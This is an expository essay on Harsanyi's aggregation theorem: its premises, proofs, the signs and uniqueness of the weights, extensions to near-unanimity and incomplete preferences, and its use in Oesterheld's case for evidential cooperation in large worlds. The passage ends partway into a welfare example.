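# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and weighted-sum compromise utility functions

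## Utility functions, unanimity and cooperation without contact

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into a group preference. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955 as part of a defence of utilitarian ethics. Roughly, if every member of a group and the group itself maximize expected utility, and the group respects the members' unanimous judgments, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, the decision theorist Oesterheld (2017) used the theorem to argue that agents scattered across a very large universe, who can never meet or communicate, should all maximize one such weighted sum.

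### Lotteries and the utility scale

In decision theory, a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, uses the word for any risky option whose probabilities the chooser knows, or is willing to act as if she knew. A bet on one number at European roulette is a lottery, with a 1/37 chance of winning, and so is an operation that has succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, its utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by its outcome's probability.

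John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM for short) worked out which preferences fit this recipe. Their axioms, in words:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle. An agent who ranks A no lower than B, and B no lower than C, also ranks A no lower than C.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two others does not change which of the two the agent prefers. What two options have in common drops out of the comparison.
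- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under a further axiom, which Stefánsson lists and other presentations leave implicit, only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, however many coin tosses produce them. An agent who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some function u, which decision theorists call a VNM utility function. The function describes the agent's preferences, and the agent need not have any such number in mind.

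Few people dispute transitivity, since an agent who violates it may pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the same goods and less money. Completeness and continuity are more open to doubt. Completeness requires a view on every pair of lotteries, however far-fetched, and it is not obvious that a rational person must have one. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for £10. Many people deny this, though as Stefánsson observes, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note. Continuity also excludes agents for whom no amount of one good makes up for the slightest loss of another.

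An agent's utilities come from her attitude to gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show this with fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, and we assign bananas utility 1 and coconuts utility 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability s at which she is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a lottery that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. The utility of an apple, a, is defined in the same way. If we replace each fruit in a coin toss between a strawberry and an apple with its equivalent banana-or-coconut lottery, the toss becomes a lottery with probability 0.5s + 0.5a of a banana. So the toss has utility 0.5s + 0.5a, which is its expected utility.

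The choice of bananas and coconuts as endpoints was arbitrary. Other endpoints would give utilities of the form c·u + d, with c above zero, which describe the same person. Other kinds of changes can alter which option has the higher expected utility, even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example with a 60% chance of rain. If walking dry without an umbrella has utility 10, carrying one has 5 and getting wet has 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are changed to 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4.

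A VNM utility function represents more than a ranking, but its zero point and unit are arbitrary. Choosing them differently makes no difference for a single agent, but it can change which option has the highest total when several agents' utilities are added. In an invented example, Ann and Bob have to choose what their town will build.

| | Ann | Bob | Sum | Sum with Ann's numbers times 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
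| Park | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Library | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pool | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 61 |

With u as her scale, Ann prefers the pool for certain (0.6) to a coin toss between park and library (0.5). Replacing u with 100u makes the values 60 and 50, and leaves her preference between these or any other two lotteries unchanged. But the option with the highest sum changes from the library to the park. Adding a constant to Ann's numbers would not have this effect, because it raises the total for every option equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that one cannot equate Alice's 10 with Bob's 10 any more than an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving. Preferences alone therefore give no reason to choose one of the last two columns over the other.

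### Unanimity

Suppose the group, like its members, has preferences over lotteries. In 1955, Harsanyi required these preferences to satisfy Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This condition is very weak, since a group whose only member is Ann could rank all lotteries in the reverse of her order and still satisfy it. Reversing the order preserves all her indifferences.

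Under Pareto indifference alone, an individual's weight in the group's sum may be zero or negative, so that her gain counts for nothing or counts against the option that brings it. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018) therefore want a stronger condition. Under Strict Pareto, the group prefers one lottery to another if everyone finds it at least as good and someone finds it better. Combined with Pareto indifference, this gives Strong Pareto, which ensures that all weights are positive. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi had already suggested a strong version in a footnote to his 1955 article. Oesterheld uses an intermediate condition, under which the group likes one lottery at least as much as another whenever every party does.

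All these conditions apply ex ante, to lotteries judged before anyone knows the outcome. A person can accept the conditions when outcomes are certain and still reject them for lotteries.

Pareto optimality concerns outcomes, unlike the similar-sounding conditions above, which concern a group's preferences. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes, usually drawn as the outer edge of the payoffs the parties can reach. A typical frontier has many points, some of which heavily favor some parties over others.

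### Near-copies in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Oesterheld adapts a twenty-player version from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Each player receives the same letter and answers it without talking to anyone. Replying "C" adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while replying "D" adds $5 to the player's own. Each player cares only about her own bank balance, and they play only once.

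Writing "D" earns a player $5 more than writing "C", no matter what the other nineteen write. If all twenty reason that way, they get $5 each when they could have had $38 each, so universal defection is not Pareto optimal. Universal cooperation is Pareto optimal, but so is the outcome in which one player defects and nineteen cooperate, which pays $43 to the defector and $36 to everyone else. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't determine how the parties should split their gains.

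Suppose the other nineteen are exact copies of you, who read the same letter in the same circumstances and reason deterministically. You cannot write "C" while a copy writes "D", so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and you would prefer that everyone cooperates. If a copy differs slightly from you, because she has lost a childhood memory or received the letter in a different font, her answer will still very probably match yours. Hofstadter named this kind of reasoning superrationality.

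Whether it is sound depends on how you compute expected utility. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that you perform the act, so the act counts as evidence about everything it correlates with. Let p be the probability that another player cooperates given that you do, and q the probability that they cooperate given that you defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 38p and defecting one of 38q + 5, so you should cooperate if p exceeds q by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With exact copies, the gap is 100 points. Causal decision theory considers only what your act causes. Your letter has no influence on the other letters, so you use the same probability in both formulas, and defecting always pays $5 more, even against exact copies.

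Philosophers have not settled whether causal or evidential decision theory is right, though more favour the causal side. In Newcomb's problem, the standard test, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she predicted that you would leave behind an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed one. Oesterheld cites a survey by Bourget and Chalmers in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured taking one, with specialists in decision theory leaning more towards both than the rest. Oesterheld, however, finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing than those for it. The case for superrationality does not depend on evidential decision theory specifically, since functional decision theory and some revised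 causal theories also recommend cooperating with a copy of oneself.

One objection is that reasoning from correlations gives bad advice in other cases. Suppose a gene causes throat abscesses and also makes people want to chew gum, while gum protects against abscesses. Chewing is then evidence of having the gene, and a naive evidential reasoner would give up gum to avoid that evidence. Oesterheld replies that this correlation comes from a gene, whereas the one between near-copies comes from similar reasoning, and that several decision theories take only the second kind into account. He adds that even an evidential reasoner may chew, because if she decides by reflecting on a study of the correlation, her decision no longer reveals much about her cravings. These replies seem sufficient to defend the near-copy case, though they will not persuade someone who thinks that only causal influence gives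 a reason to act.

### From copies to a large universe

Superrationality rarely matters on Earth because people are not near-copies of each other and usually have much better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. Once you know how the other players have answered, your own answer gives you no further evidence about theirs.

A large enough universe changes both conditions. Many cosmological theories imply far more space than anyone can observe, perhaps an infinite amount. That space would contain a vast number of civilizations that no signal from Earth will ever reach. Oesterheld calls any such world a multiverse, whether or not it consists of separate universes. Among so many agents, some will reason about decisions much as we do, and we cannot find out what they chose. Large numbers can also make up for weak correlations. If each of a billion distant agents is one percentage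 point more likely to cooperate given that we do, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

These agents must also want different things, or there would be nothing to trade. The Center on Long-Term Risk's introductory post *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* argues that values and decision procedures vary independently, since arithmetic and decision theory are the same for an agent who wants apples and one who wants money. Suppose, in Oesterheld's example, that you care only about reducing suffering and live where little of it remains. You can add 1 unit to your own goal, or 100 units to the goals of distant agents who also value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent who values interesting art has no easy ways left to produce more, but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If her reasoning resembles yours, your decision to help is evidence that she helps too. Oesterheld called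 this idea multiverse-wide superrationality. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), as in Treutlein (2023), *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

Under ECL, you benefit whichever agents you can benefit most, even if they are not the ones who can help you. You expect agents who reason like you to do the same, and some of them are well placed to serve your values. It is unclear how similar to you these agents must be. The Center on Long-Term Risk post concedes that two people on Earth may hardly ever be similar enough, and that it is "far from a trivial assumption" that your choice is evidence about agents with other goals.

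### When is helping worth the cost?

Oesterheld offers a calculation for the simplest case. There are n agents whose decisions match perfectly. Each can either gain b_u units of utility for itself, or give b_other units to each of k agents picked at random from the n. If you keep the benefit, everyone does, and you end up with b_u. If you give, everyone gives. Each of the n givers then picks you with probability k/n, so you can expect n · (k/n) · b_other = k·b_other. You should therefore help if

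k·b_other > b_u.

The number n has cancelled out, and agents outside the correlated group do not appear. With k = 1, your own goals get no priority over anyone else's, so helping a stranger is right whenever it does the stranger more good than the same effort would do you.

Oesterheld acknowledges that the assumptions are unrealistic. They are that every agent faces the same choice with the same stakes, that goals are orthogonal (a benefit to one agent is on average neutral for the rest), that behaviour in other universes can serve all agents' values to the same extent, and that utility is comparable between agents. VNM utility functions don't provide this comparability, because the unit of each agent's scale is arbitrary. The final inequality compares two amounts on your own scale, but the claim that everyone faces the same b_u and b_other already presupposes a common unit.

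The argument also depends more on perfect correlation than it may seem to. Suppose each other agent is only 1% more likely to give if you give. For large n the condition becomes roughly 0.01·k·b_other > b_u, so with k = 1 the help must be worth about a hundred times what you give up by helping. Adding agents does not improve this, because each additional giver is also an additional candidate for the gift. Oesterheld expects many weak correlations to have much the same implications as a few strong ones, but a larger number of agents makes up for weak correlation only where one act benefits many of them at once, as when relieving suffering in one place counts for everyone anywhere who cares about suffering. This is the case in Treutlein's model, where an agent gains from a compromise if what it expects to gain from agents with other values outweighs what it expects to lose because agents who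 share its values compromise too, with each side weighted by how common the agent believes those agents to be.

A utility function is additively separable if it is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent's action. A total utilitarian, who adds up well-being across the universe, has such a function. An average utilitarian does not, and neither does someone who wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere but does not care whether there is a second. The disagreement point is the list of utilities that the parties would get without a compromise. In ordinary bargaining, these are the utilities they get if talks fail. ECL involves no talks, and Treutlein leaves open what should replace that outcome as the disagreement point.

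Symmetry is the hardest assumption to give up, as Oesterheld shows with an example of three players who own cake and reason alike but cannot communicate. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. Each may send cake to the others, and nobody sees what they receive until everyone has sent theirs. In one division Oesterheld describes, player 1 ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry and player 3 with two vanilla, which leaves everyone better off than at the start. This division is not Pareto optimal, since player 1 could swap the strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes and gain while player 3 loses nothing. Infinitely many other divisions also leave everyone better off,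 and they favour different players.

When all twenty players held the same letter, each could decide by doing what she would want the others to do. Here no two players have the same cakes or the same tastes, and it is not obvious which act of player 2 corresponds to a given act of player 1. If each player maximizes her own utility, nobody sends anything, so they need something else to maximize.

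## What Harsanyi's aggregation theorem says and why it is true

By Harsanyi's theorem, a shared objective for the three cake owners must be a weighted sum of their utility functions if it ranks lotteries by expected utility and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all three owners are. An example with two people and four outcomes illustrates most of the reasoning.

### Four outcomes

Ann and Bob may each receive a concert ticket. Each cares only about their own ticket, with utility 1 for getting it and 0 for going without. The last two rows of the table are coin tosses between outcomes, and the last three columns are rules a group might use to score the outcomes.

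| | Ann | Bob | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets a ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss: neither or both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss: Ann only or Bob only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In either toss Ann has a 50% chance of a ticket, and so does Bob. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so under Pareto indifference the group must be indifferent too. If W is the group's VNM utility function, the expected values of the two tosses have to match:

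0.5·W(neither) + 0.5·W(both) = 0.5·W(Ann only) + 0.5·W(Bob only).

The zero point of W is arbitrary, so we can set W(neither) = 0, which leaves

W(both) = W(Ann only) + W(Bob only).

The group therefore values the two tickets together at the sum of their separate values. It may value Ann's ticket more than Bob's, but it can't value a ticket less because the other person already has one, or more because it would make Ann and Bob equal.

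Scoring outcomes by the minimum, product or maximum of Ann's and Bob's utilities violates Pareto indifference. Neither Ann nor Bob cares whether the toss gives out two tickets or none, or gives out exactly one. But the minimum and the product both score the first toss 0.5 and the second 0, while the maximum scores them 0.5 and 1. The scores differ because all three rules are sensitive to whether the tickets arrive together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk base their proof of the theorem on the same comparison, using fruit that Ann and Bob receive either together or in turn.

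A group could take expectations first, and rank lotteries by the lower of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. Both tosses then score 0.5, as Pareto indifference requires. But "Ann only" scores 0 and "Bob only" scores 0, while a toss between them scores 0.5. An expected utility maximizer never prefers a mixture of two options to both of the options, so this group violates independence. (Some philosophers think the group is right to prefer the toss, because it is fairer.)

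The four outcomes make W additive, but they don't determine how W depends on each person's utility. If a and b are Ann's and Bob's utilities, the formula log₂(1 + a) + b² also gives 0, 1, 1 and 2. Suppose that in a fifth outcome Bob gets nothing and Ann gets a seat behind a pillar, with utility 0.5. Ann is indifferent between this seat and a coin toss between "Ann only" and "neither", and Bob has utility 0 either way. The group's utility for the seat must therefore be 0.5, half of W(Ann only). The formula gives about 0.585, so it violates Pareto indifference as well.

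### The premises and the conclusion

The general theorem concerns n individuals and a finite set of outcomes. It has three premises, and the names of the first two come from *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023).

- Individual rationality: each individual's preferences over lotteries on these outcomes satisfy the VNM axioms, so a VNM utility function uᵢ represents them.
- Collective rationality: the group also has preferences over these lotteries, and they satisfy the same axioms, so a VNM utility function W represents them.
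- Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that there are numbers λ1, ..., λn and c such that, for every outcome x,

W(x) = λ1·u1(x) + ... + λn·un(x) + c.

The constant c does not affect the group's ranking, and we can remove it by choosing a suitable zero point for W. The converse also holds, since a weighted sum assigns the same value to two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utility. Pareto indifference is the only link between the individual preferences and the group's, as Weymark (1994) points out in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem with Alternative Pareto Principles*.

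Individual rationality doesn't require selfishness, so Ann's utility function may rank outcomes by what happens to Bob or to people she will never meet. But Hänni thinks there are reasons to accept Pareto indifference only for preferences about one's own welfare, which would exclude many of the goals that matter for ECL.

Collective rationality is the premise most open to dispute in practice, because it treats the group as a single agent with preferences over every gamble. Hänni lists cases where this may be plausible, including a family, the European Union, a person acting for her future selves, and alien species that agree to pursue common goals. But he suspects that some groups may reasonably have preferences that they don't hold on behalf of any member, and Pareto indifference fails for such groups.

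The theorem requires all parties and the group to accept the same probabilities in each lottery. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), reviewing earlier work in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, note that the theorem fails with personal probabilities unless everyone shares them.

### The proof

For any lottery p, let U(p) be the list of the individuals' expected utilities and W(p) be the group's expected utility. In the ticket example, U(p) is (0.5, 0.5) for both tosses.

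If two lotteries have the same list U(p), everyone is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the group is too. W(p) therefore depends only on U(p), and we can write W(p) = f(U(p)) for some function f. Other differences between lotteries, such as whether Ann's and Bob's outcomes are correlated, do not affect W.

The set of all lists that some lottery attains is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. We can reach any point on the segment between U(p) and U(q) by choosing p with probability t and q otherwise. This gives each individual t times her expected utility from p plus 1 − t times her expected utility from q. In the ticket example, the set is a square with corners at the four outcomes.

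The group's expected utility from this mixture is t·W(p) + (1 − t)·W(q), because the group maximizes expected utility too. If a and b are the lists of p and q, this gives

f(t·a + (1 − t)·b) = t·f(a) + (1 − t)·f(b).

So f changes at a constant rate along every straight line in the set. For two individuals, its graph is therefore a piece of a plane above the set of attainable lists, and every such plane has an equation of the form λ1·a1 + λ2·a2 + c. With n individuals, the equation has n weights. Such a function is called affine, and Coulhon and Mongin (1989) prove in general that a function with the mixing property on a convex set is affine. Applying this result to lotteries that yield one outcome for certain gives the theorem.

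Hänni gives a different proof, inspired by one that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1992. It treats each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome. If W were not a weighted sum of the individual functions plus a constant, it would have a nonzero part w at right angles to all the individual vectors and to the constant vector (1, 1, ..., 1). The proof starts from the lottery in which all outcomes are equally likely and adds a small multiple k·w to the probabilities. The probabilities still sum to 1, since w is at right angles to the constant vector, and no individual's expected utility changes, since w is also at right angles to each individual's vector. But the group's expected utility rises by k times the squared length of w, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

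For the minimum rule in the ticket example, w is (0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25), with the outcomes in the table's order. Adding w to the equal probabilities gives the toss between "neither" and "both", and subtracting it gives the toss between "Ann only" and "Bob only". So Hänni's argument leads to the same two lotteries that ruled out the minimum rule earlier.

The premises may seem suspiciously weak for such a strong conclusion. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick*, also the source of the logarithmic formula above, applies the same reasoning to holidays. Suppose that the value of a holiday depends only on its distance and duration, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a lottery between two holidays counts as having the average of their distances and the average of their durations. The steps of the proof then show that value is a weighted sum of distance and duration. This is absurd, because the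 argument works equally well whether one measures distance in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres, and value can't be linear in both.

The absurdity arises because we are free to decide that distance averages over lotteries. We have no such freedom with VNM utility, because Ann's own choices between lotteries determine which scale averages correctly, up to its zero point and unit. The objection therefore does not affect the theorem itself. But anyone who takes the individual numbers to be amounts of welfare needs a further argument that welfare averages in the same way, and philosophers dispute whether there is one. The post also correctly identifies the crucial premise, that the group's value for a lottery depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. This premise rules out in advance any concern for how their fortunes are correlated.

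### The gap in Harsanyi's own proof

Harsanyi's first proof of the theorem, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), relied on an unstated assumption. d'Aspremont and Mongin identify it as Independent Prospects, which requires that for each individual there are two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that individual is not. The ticket example satisfies this condition, since only Ann cares about the difference between "neither" and "Ann only". A group that contains two people with identical preferences violates it, because those two are always indifferent between the same lotteries.

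Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in unpublished notes of 1981 showed that the theorem doesn't need the hidden assumption. In 1983 the philosopher Michael Resnik published what Coulhon and Mongin call an alleged counterexample, under the title *A Restriction on a Theorem of Harsanyi*. New proofs without the assumption followed in Fishburn's *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1984) and Border's *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985). Coulhon and Mongin consider Domotor's and Fishburn's versions the most general, while Border's is a short argument that separates two sets by a plane. The proof above doesn't need the assumption either. If the individuals' utilities are tied together, the set of attainable lists is thinner, for example a line instead of a square. The function f is still affine on that set, but more than one choice of weights describes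 it.

### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, and these can arise in less obvious cases than a group that reverses Ann's ranking. In the earlier example, a town has to choose between a park (utility 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob), a library (0 and 3) and a pool (0.6 and 1). Suppose the council scores each option by the lower of its two utilities, which gives 0, 0 and 0.6, and ranks lotteries by their expected score.

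With tickets, this rule violated Pareto indifference. Here it does not, because with only these three options no two different lotteries leave both Ann and Bob indifferent. So the theorem applies, and the council's utility function is indeed a weighted sum plus a constant:

W = −9·(Ann's utility) − 3·(Bob's utility) + 9.

Both weights are negative. A lottery with a 60% chance of the park and a 40% chance of the library shows why this is a problem. Ann's expected utility is 0.6 from either the lottery or the pool, while Bob's is 1.2 from the lottery and 1 from the pool. Ann is indifferent and Bob prefers the lottery, yet the council prefers the pool.

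Stronger Pareto conditions exclude such cases. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato combines the results into a single theorem. Oesterheld's intermediate condition, which Pivato calls Semistrong Pareto, makes the weights zero or positive, while Strong Pareto makes them all positive.

The reason is easiest to see when Independent Prospects holds, because there are then two lotteries between which only Ann has a preference. The group's expected utilities for these lotteries differ by the difference in Ann's expected utilities multiplied by her weight. Under Semistrong Pareto, the group can't prefer the lottery she likes less, so her weight isn't negative. Under Strong Pareto, the group must prefer the one she likes more, so her weight is positive.

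Where no such pair exists, Hänni uses a geometric argument for the semistrong case. Weighted sums of the individual functions with non-negative weights, plus any constant, form a cone. If W lay outside this cone, a plane would separate it from the cone, and the direction perpendicular to the plane would describe a shift in probabilities that the group dislikes but no individual does, which semistrong Pareto forbids.

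The theorem that Oesterheld invokes therefore allows a compromise that gives one party all the weight. A dictator's utility function satisfies Semistrong Pareto because if every party likes one lottery at least as much as another, the dictator does too, and so does the group. A group that is indifferent between all lotteries also satisfies the condition, with every weight at zero. Strong Pareto rules out both dictatorship and complete indifference, but it would still allow a weight of 1 for one party and a billionth for each of the rest.

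### When the weights are unique

If Independent Prospects holds, the group's preferences determine the weights up to a common factor, as Pivato states. This factor only changes the unit of W. Without Independent Prospects, the same group preferences can fit very different weights.

Suppose a third resident, Carol, joins the town, and her utilities happen to be the average of Ann's and Bob's.

| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Sum of all three |
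|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Library | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Pool | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The last column gives each resident a weight of 1. The same numbers result if Ann and Bob each have a weight of 1.5 and Carol has 0, or if Carol has 3 and the other two have 0. The group's preferences therefore don't determine whether Carol counts for nothing, for a third of the total or for everything. Strong Pareto makes all weights positive only in the sense that some set of positive weights fits the group's preferences. Sets with zeros, or even negative numbers, may fit them too.

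Independent Prospects requires the individual utility functions and the constant function to be linearly independent. For n individuals, this is possible only if there are at least n + 1 outcomes, so three outcomes are too few for three people. Even with many more outcomes, the condition fails whenever one person's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant.

### Why equal weights do not follow

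Even when the weights are unique, they need not be equal. Giving everyone the same weight is not fully defined until someone chooses the units, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary.

A related criticism, which d'Aspremont and Mongin attribute to Amartya Sen, is that the theorem deals with only one set of individual preferences at a time. If Ann's tastes changed, the premises would allow the group to use entirely different weights. The formula would then not express the fixed rule that a utilitarian needs.

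d’Aspremont and Mongin respond by keeping the preferences fixed and letting the utility functions vary over all the VNM functions that represent them. They assume that only the resulting utility numbers matter to the group's ranking, and that every combination of numbers can arise. They then add Anonymity, the condition that swapping the numbers of two individuals makes no difference. Together with Strict Pareto and independence, this yields the plain, unweighted sum. But to swap Ann's 1 for Bob's 1 is already to treat the two as the same amount, so Anonymity brings in the common unit that preferences could not supply.

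They also show that, in their framework, independence is equivalent to a condition economists traditionally use to express comparisons of utility differences between people. Under this condition, multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive factor and adding a separate constant for each person doesn't change the group's ranking. They anticipate the objection that such comparisons require this invariance but that it isn't enough to make them meaningful. The objection seems right, because a formula may treat Ann's and Bob's units as equal even if no fact makes them equal.

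Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, apply anonymity to preferences instead of numbers. If Ann and Bob exchanged preferences, the group's ranking would stay the same. Combined with expected utility, Strong Pareto and conditions on which options may influence the ranking, this yields an unweighted sum of individual utilities, with each person's worst option set to 0 and best to 1. One version of their theorem takes the worst and best from the options currently available, and the other takes them from all conceivable options. In the first version, Ann's and Bob's scores for the park, the library and the pool add up to 1, 1 and about 0.93. The library and the park now tie, whereas the library led 3 to 1 on the original numbers. So anyone who accepts enough extra conditions can justify equal weights, but Harsanyi's premises don't include those conditions.

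### When the group nearly respects unanimity

Real groups may not satisfy Pareto indifference exactly, but if the violations are small, W is still close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves this with an explicit bound. If the group's expected utilities for two lotteries differ by at most ε whenever every individual is indifferent between them, then some weighted sum plus a constant is within ε/2 of W for every lottery. The converse is also true.

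In the concert ticket example, the minimum rule's largest violation of Pareto indifference is 0.5, the difference between the two coin tosses. By the bound, some weighted sum should therefore come within 0.25 of the minimum, and 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25 does. It is too low by 0.25 when both people or neither have a ticket, and too high by 0.25 when only one does.

The bound does not grow with the number of individuals. It also limits how often the group's choices depart from the weighted sum, because the two functions can rank a pair of lotteries in opposite orders only if their values under W are within ε of each other.

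However, ε means little unless it is compared with the range of W, since any function is within half its range of a constant. Nascimento adapts an example of Weymark's in which one person likes only the first of three outcomes and another likes only the second and third, equally. Both are indifferent between the second and the third, but the group gives the third utility 1, the second α and the first 0, so the violation is 1 − α. If α is 0.9, some weighted sum stays within 0.05 of the group's function. If α is 0, the group values only the third outcome, although both people are indifferent between it and the second. The violation is then as large as the range of W, and the result has no content because a constant already meets the bound.

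Nascimento also proves the corresponding result for Semistrong Pareto. If the group never rates a lottery more than ε below one that everyone finds no better, the nearby weighted sum has no negative weights. The analogous near-version of Strong Pareto does not guarantee strictly positive weights. In one of his counterexamples, a group with a single individual satisfies it, but the only weighted sums within ε/2 of W give that individual a weight of zero or less. To guarantee positive weights, he needs a stronger condition that also excludes sequences of lotteries that come ever closer to a violation.

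### Incomplete preferences

The theorem assumes completeness, one of the more doubtful VNM axioms, for both the individuals and the group. Danan and colleagues drop it for both. An agent then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees. If the functions disagree, the agent cannot compare the lotteries. Suppose Ann is unsure how much she would enjoy the pool, and the utility functions in her set give it every value from 0.2 to 0.8. She then cannot compare the pool with a coin toss between park and library, which has utility 0.5 for her.

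Danan and colleagues show that, under Semistrong Pareto and a technical condition on the individuals' sets of utility functions, each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, with no negative weights. The condition holds, for example, if every person's set comes from finitely many functions. If it fails, some of the group's functions may be only limits of such sums.

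Pareto indifference gives a weaker result. The group's function may combine two functions from the same person's set, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight. In one example, the group's utilities for four outcomes are 4, 1, 1 and 0. The first person has a single function, with values 1, 1, 0 and 0. The second has (1, 0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 1, 0) and all weighted averages of the two. The group's function equals the first person's, plus twice the second person's first function, minus the second person's other function. No weighted sum that uses only one function per person produces it. The weights are also less tightly determined than before, because the same group function can result from different selections within the individual sets as well as from different weights.

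The group can be less undecided than its members. For example, it could set Ann's utility for the pool at 0.8, ignore the other values she considers possible, and rank every lottery. It could also be more undecided than they are, and compare two lotteries only when everyone agrees. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, object to letting the group be less undecided, because it may then discard a utility function even if every member considers it plausible.

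Kurata and Nakamura propose a further condition, Pareto*, which says that if no individual finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, then neither does the group. This applies even when some people prefer q and the rest cannot decide, where the ordinary Pareto conditions impose no restriction. They assume that every utility function in every individual's set ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way. Pareto* then holds exactly when, however one function is picked from each person's set, the group has a utility function that is a weighted sum of those picked, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. If everyone has the same set, Semistrong Pareto and Pareto* together imply that the group has that set too, apart from differences in zero point and unit.

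Pareto* makes it difficult for a group with undecided members to have a single objective. Suppose the town might also suffer a flood, with utility −1 for both Ann and Bob, so that everyone prefers the pool to the flood. Ann's utility for the pool might take any value from 0.2 to 0.8, and for each of these values the group needs a weighted sum that uses it. A single group utility function can fit all of these values only if Ann's weight is zero.

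## Whether the weighted sum measures welfare

Harsanyi meant his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total. The classical utilitarians gave little reason for adding. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out, Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on each person but never explained why they should sum them and not combine them in some other way. The theorem supplies a reason if two claims hold:

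- The group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' VNM utility functions.
- Each individual's VNM utility function measures her well-being, apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the theorem but thought Harsanyi had no argument for the claim that the weighted sum measures welfare. This objection is separate from Sen's criticism that the weights may change with people's tastes.

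### Caution and well-being

Sen granted that VNM utilities help predict choices between lotteries, but saw no obligation to use them when discussing welfare. In a 1986 passage quoted in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015), he complained that Harsanyi has "no independent concept of individual utilities" of which social welfare could be the sum.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose w measures well-being on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ann and Bob both have the VNM utility function u = √w. Both are then cautious enough to be indifferent between a well-being of 25 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 100. Both options have an expected utility of 5, although the toss has an expected well-being of 50. A council that weights Ann and Bob equally must choose between two policies.

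| | Ann's w | Bob's w | Total w | Ann's u | Bob's u | Total u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal policy | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal policy | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

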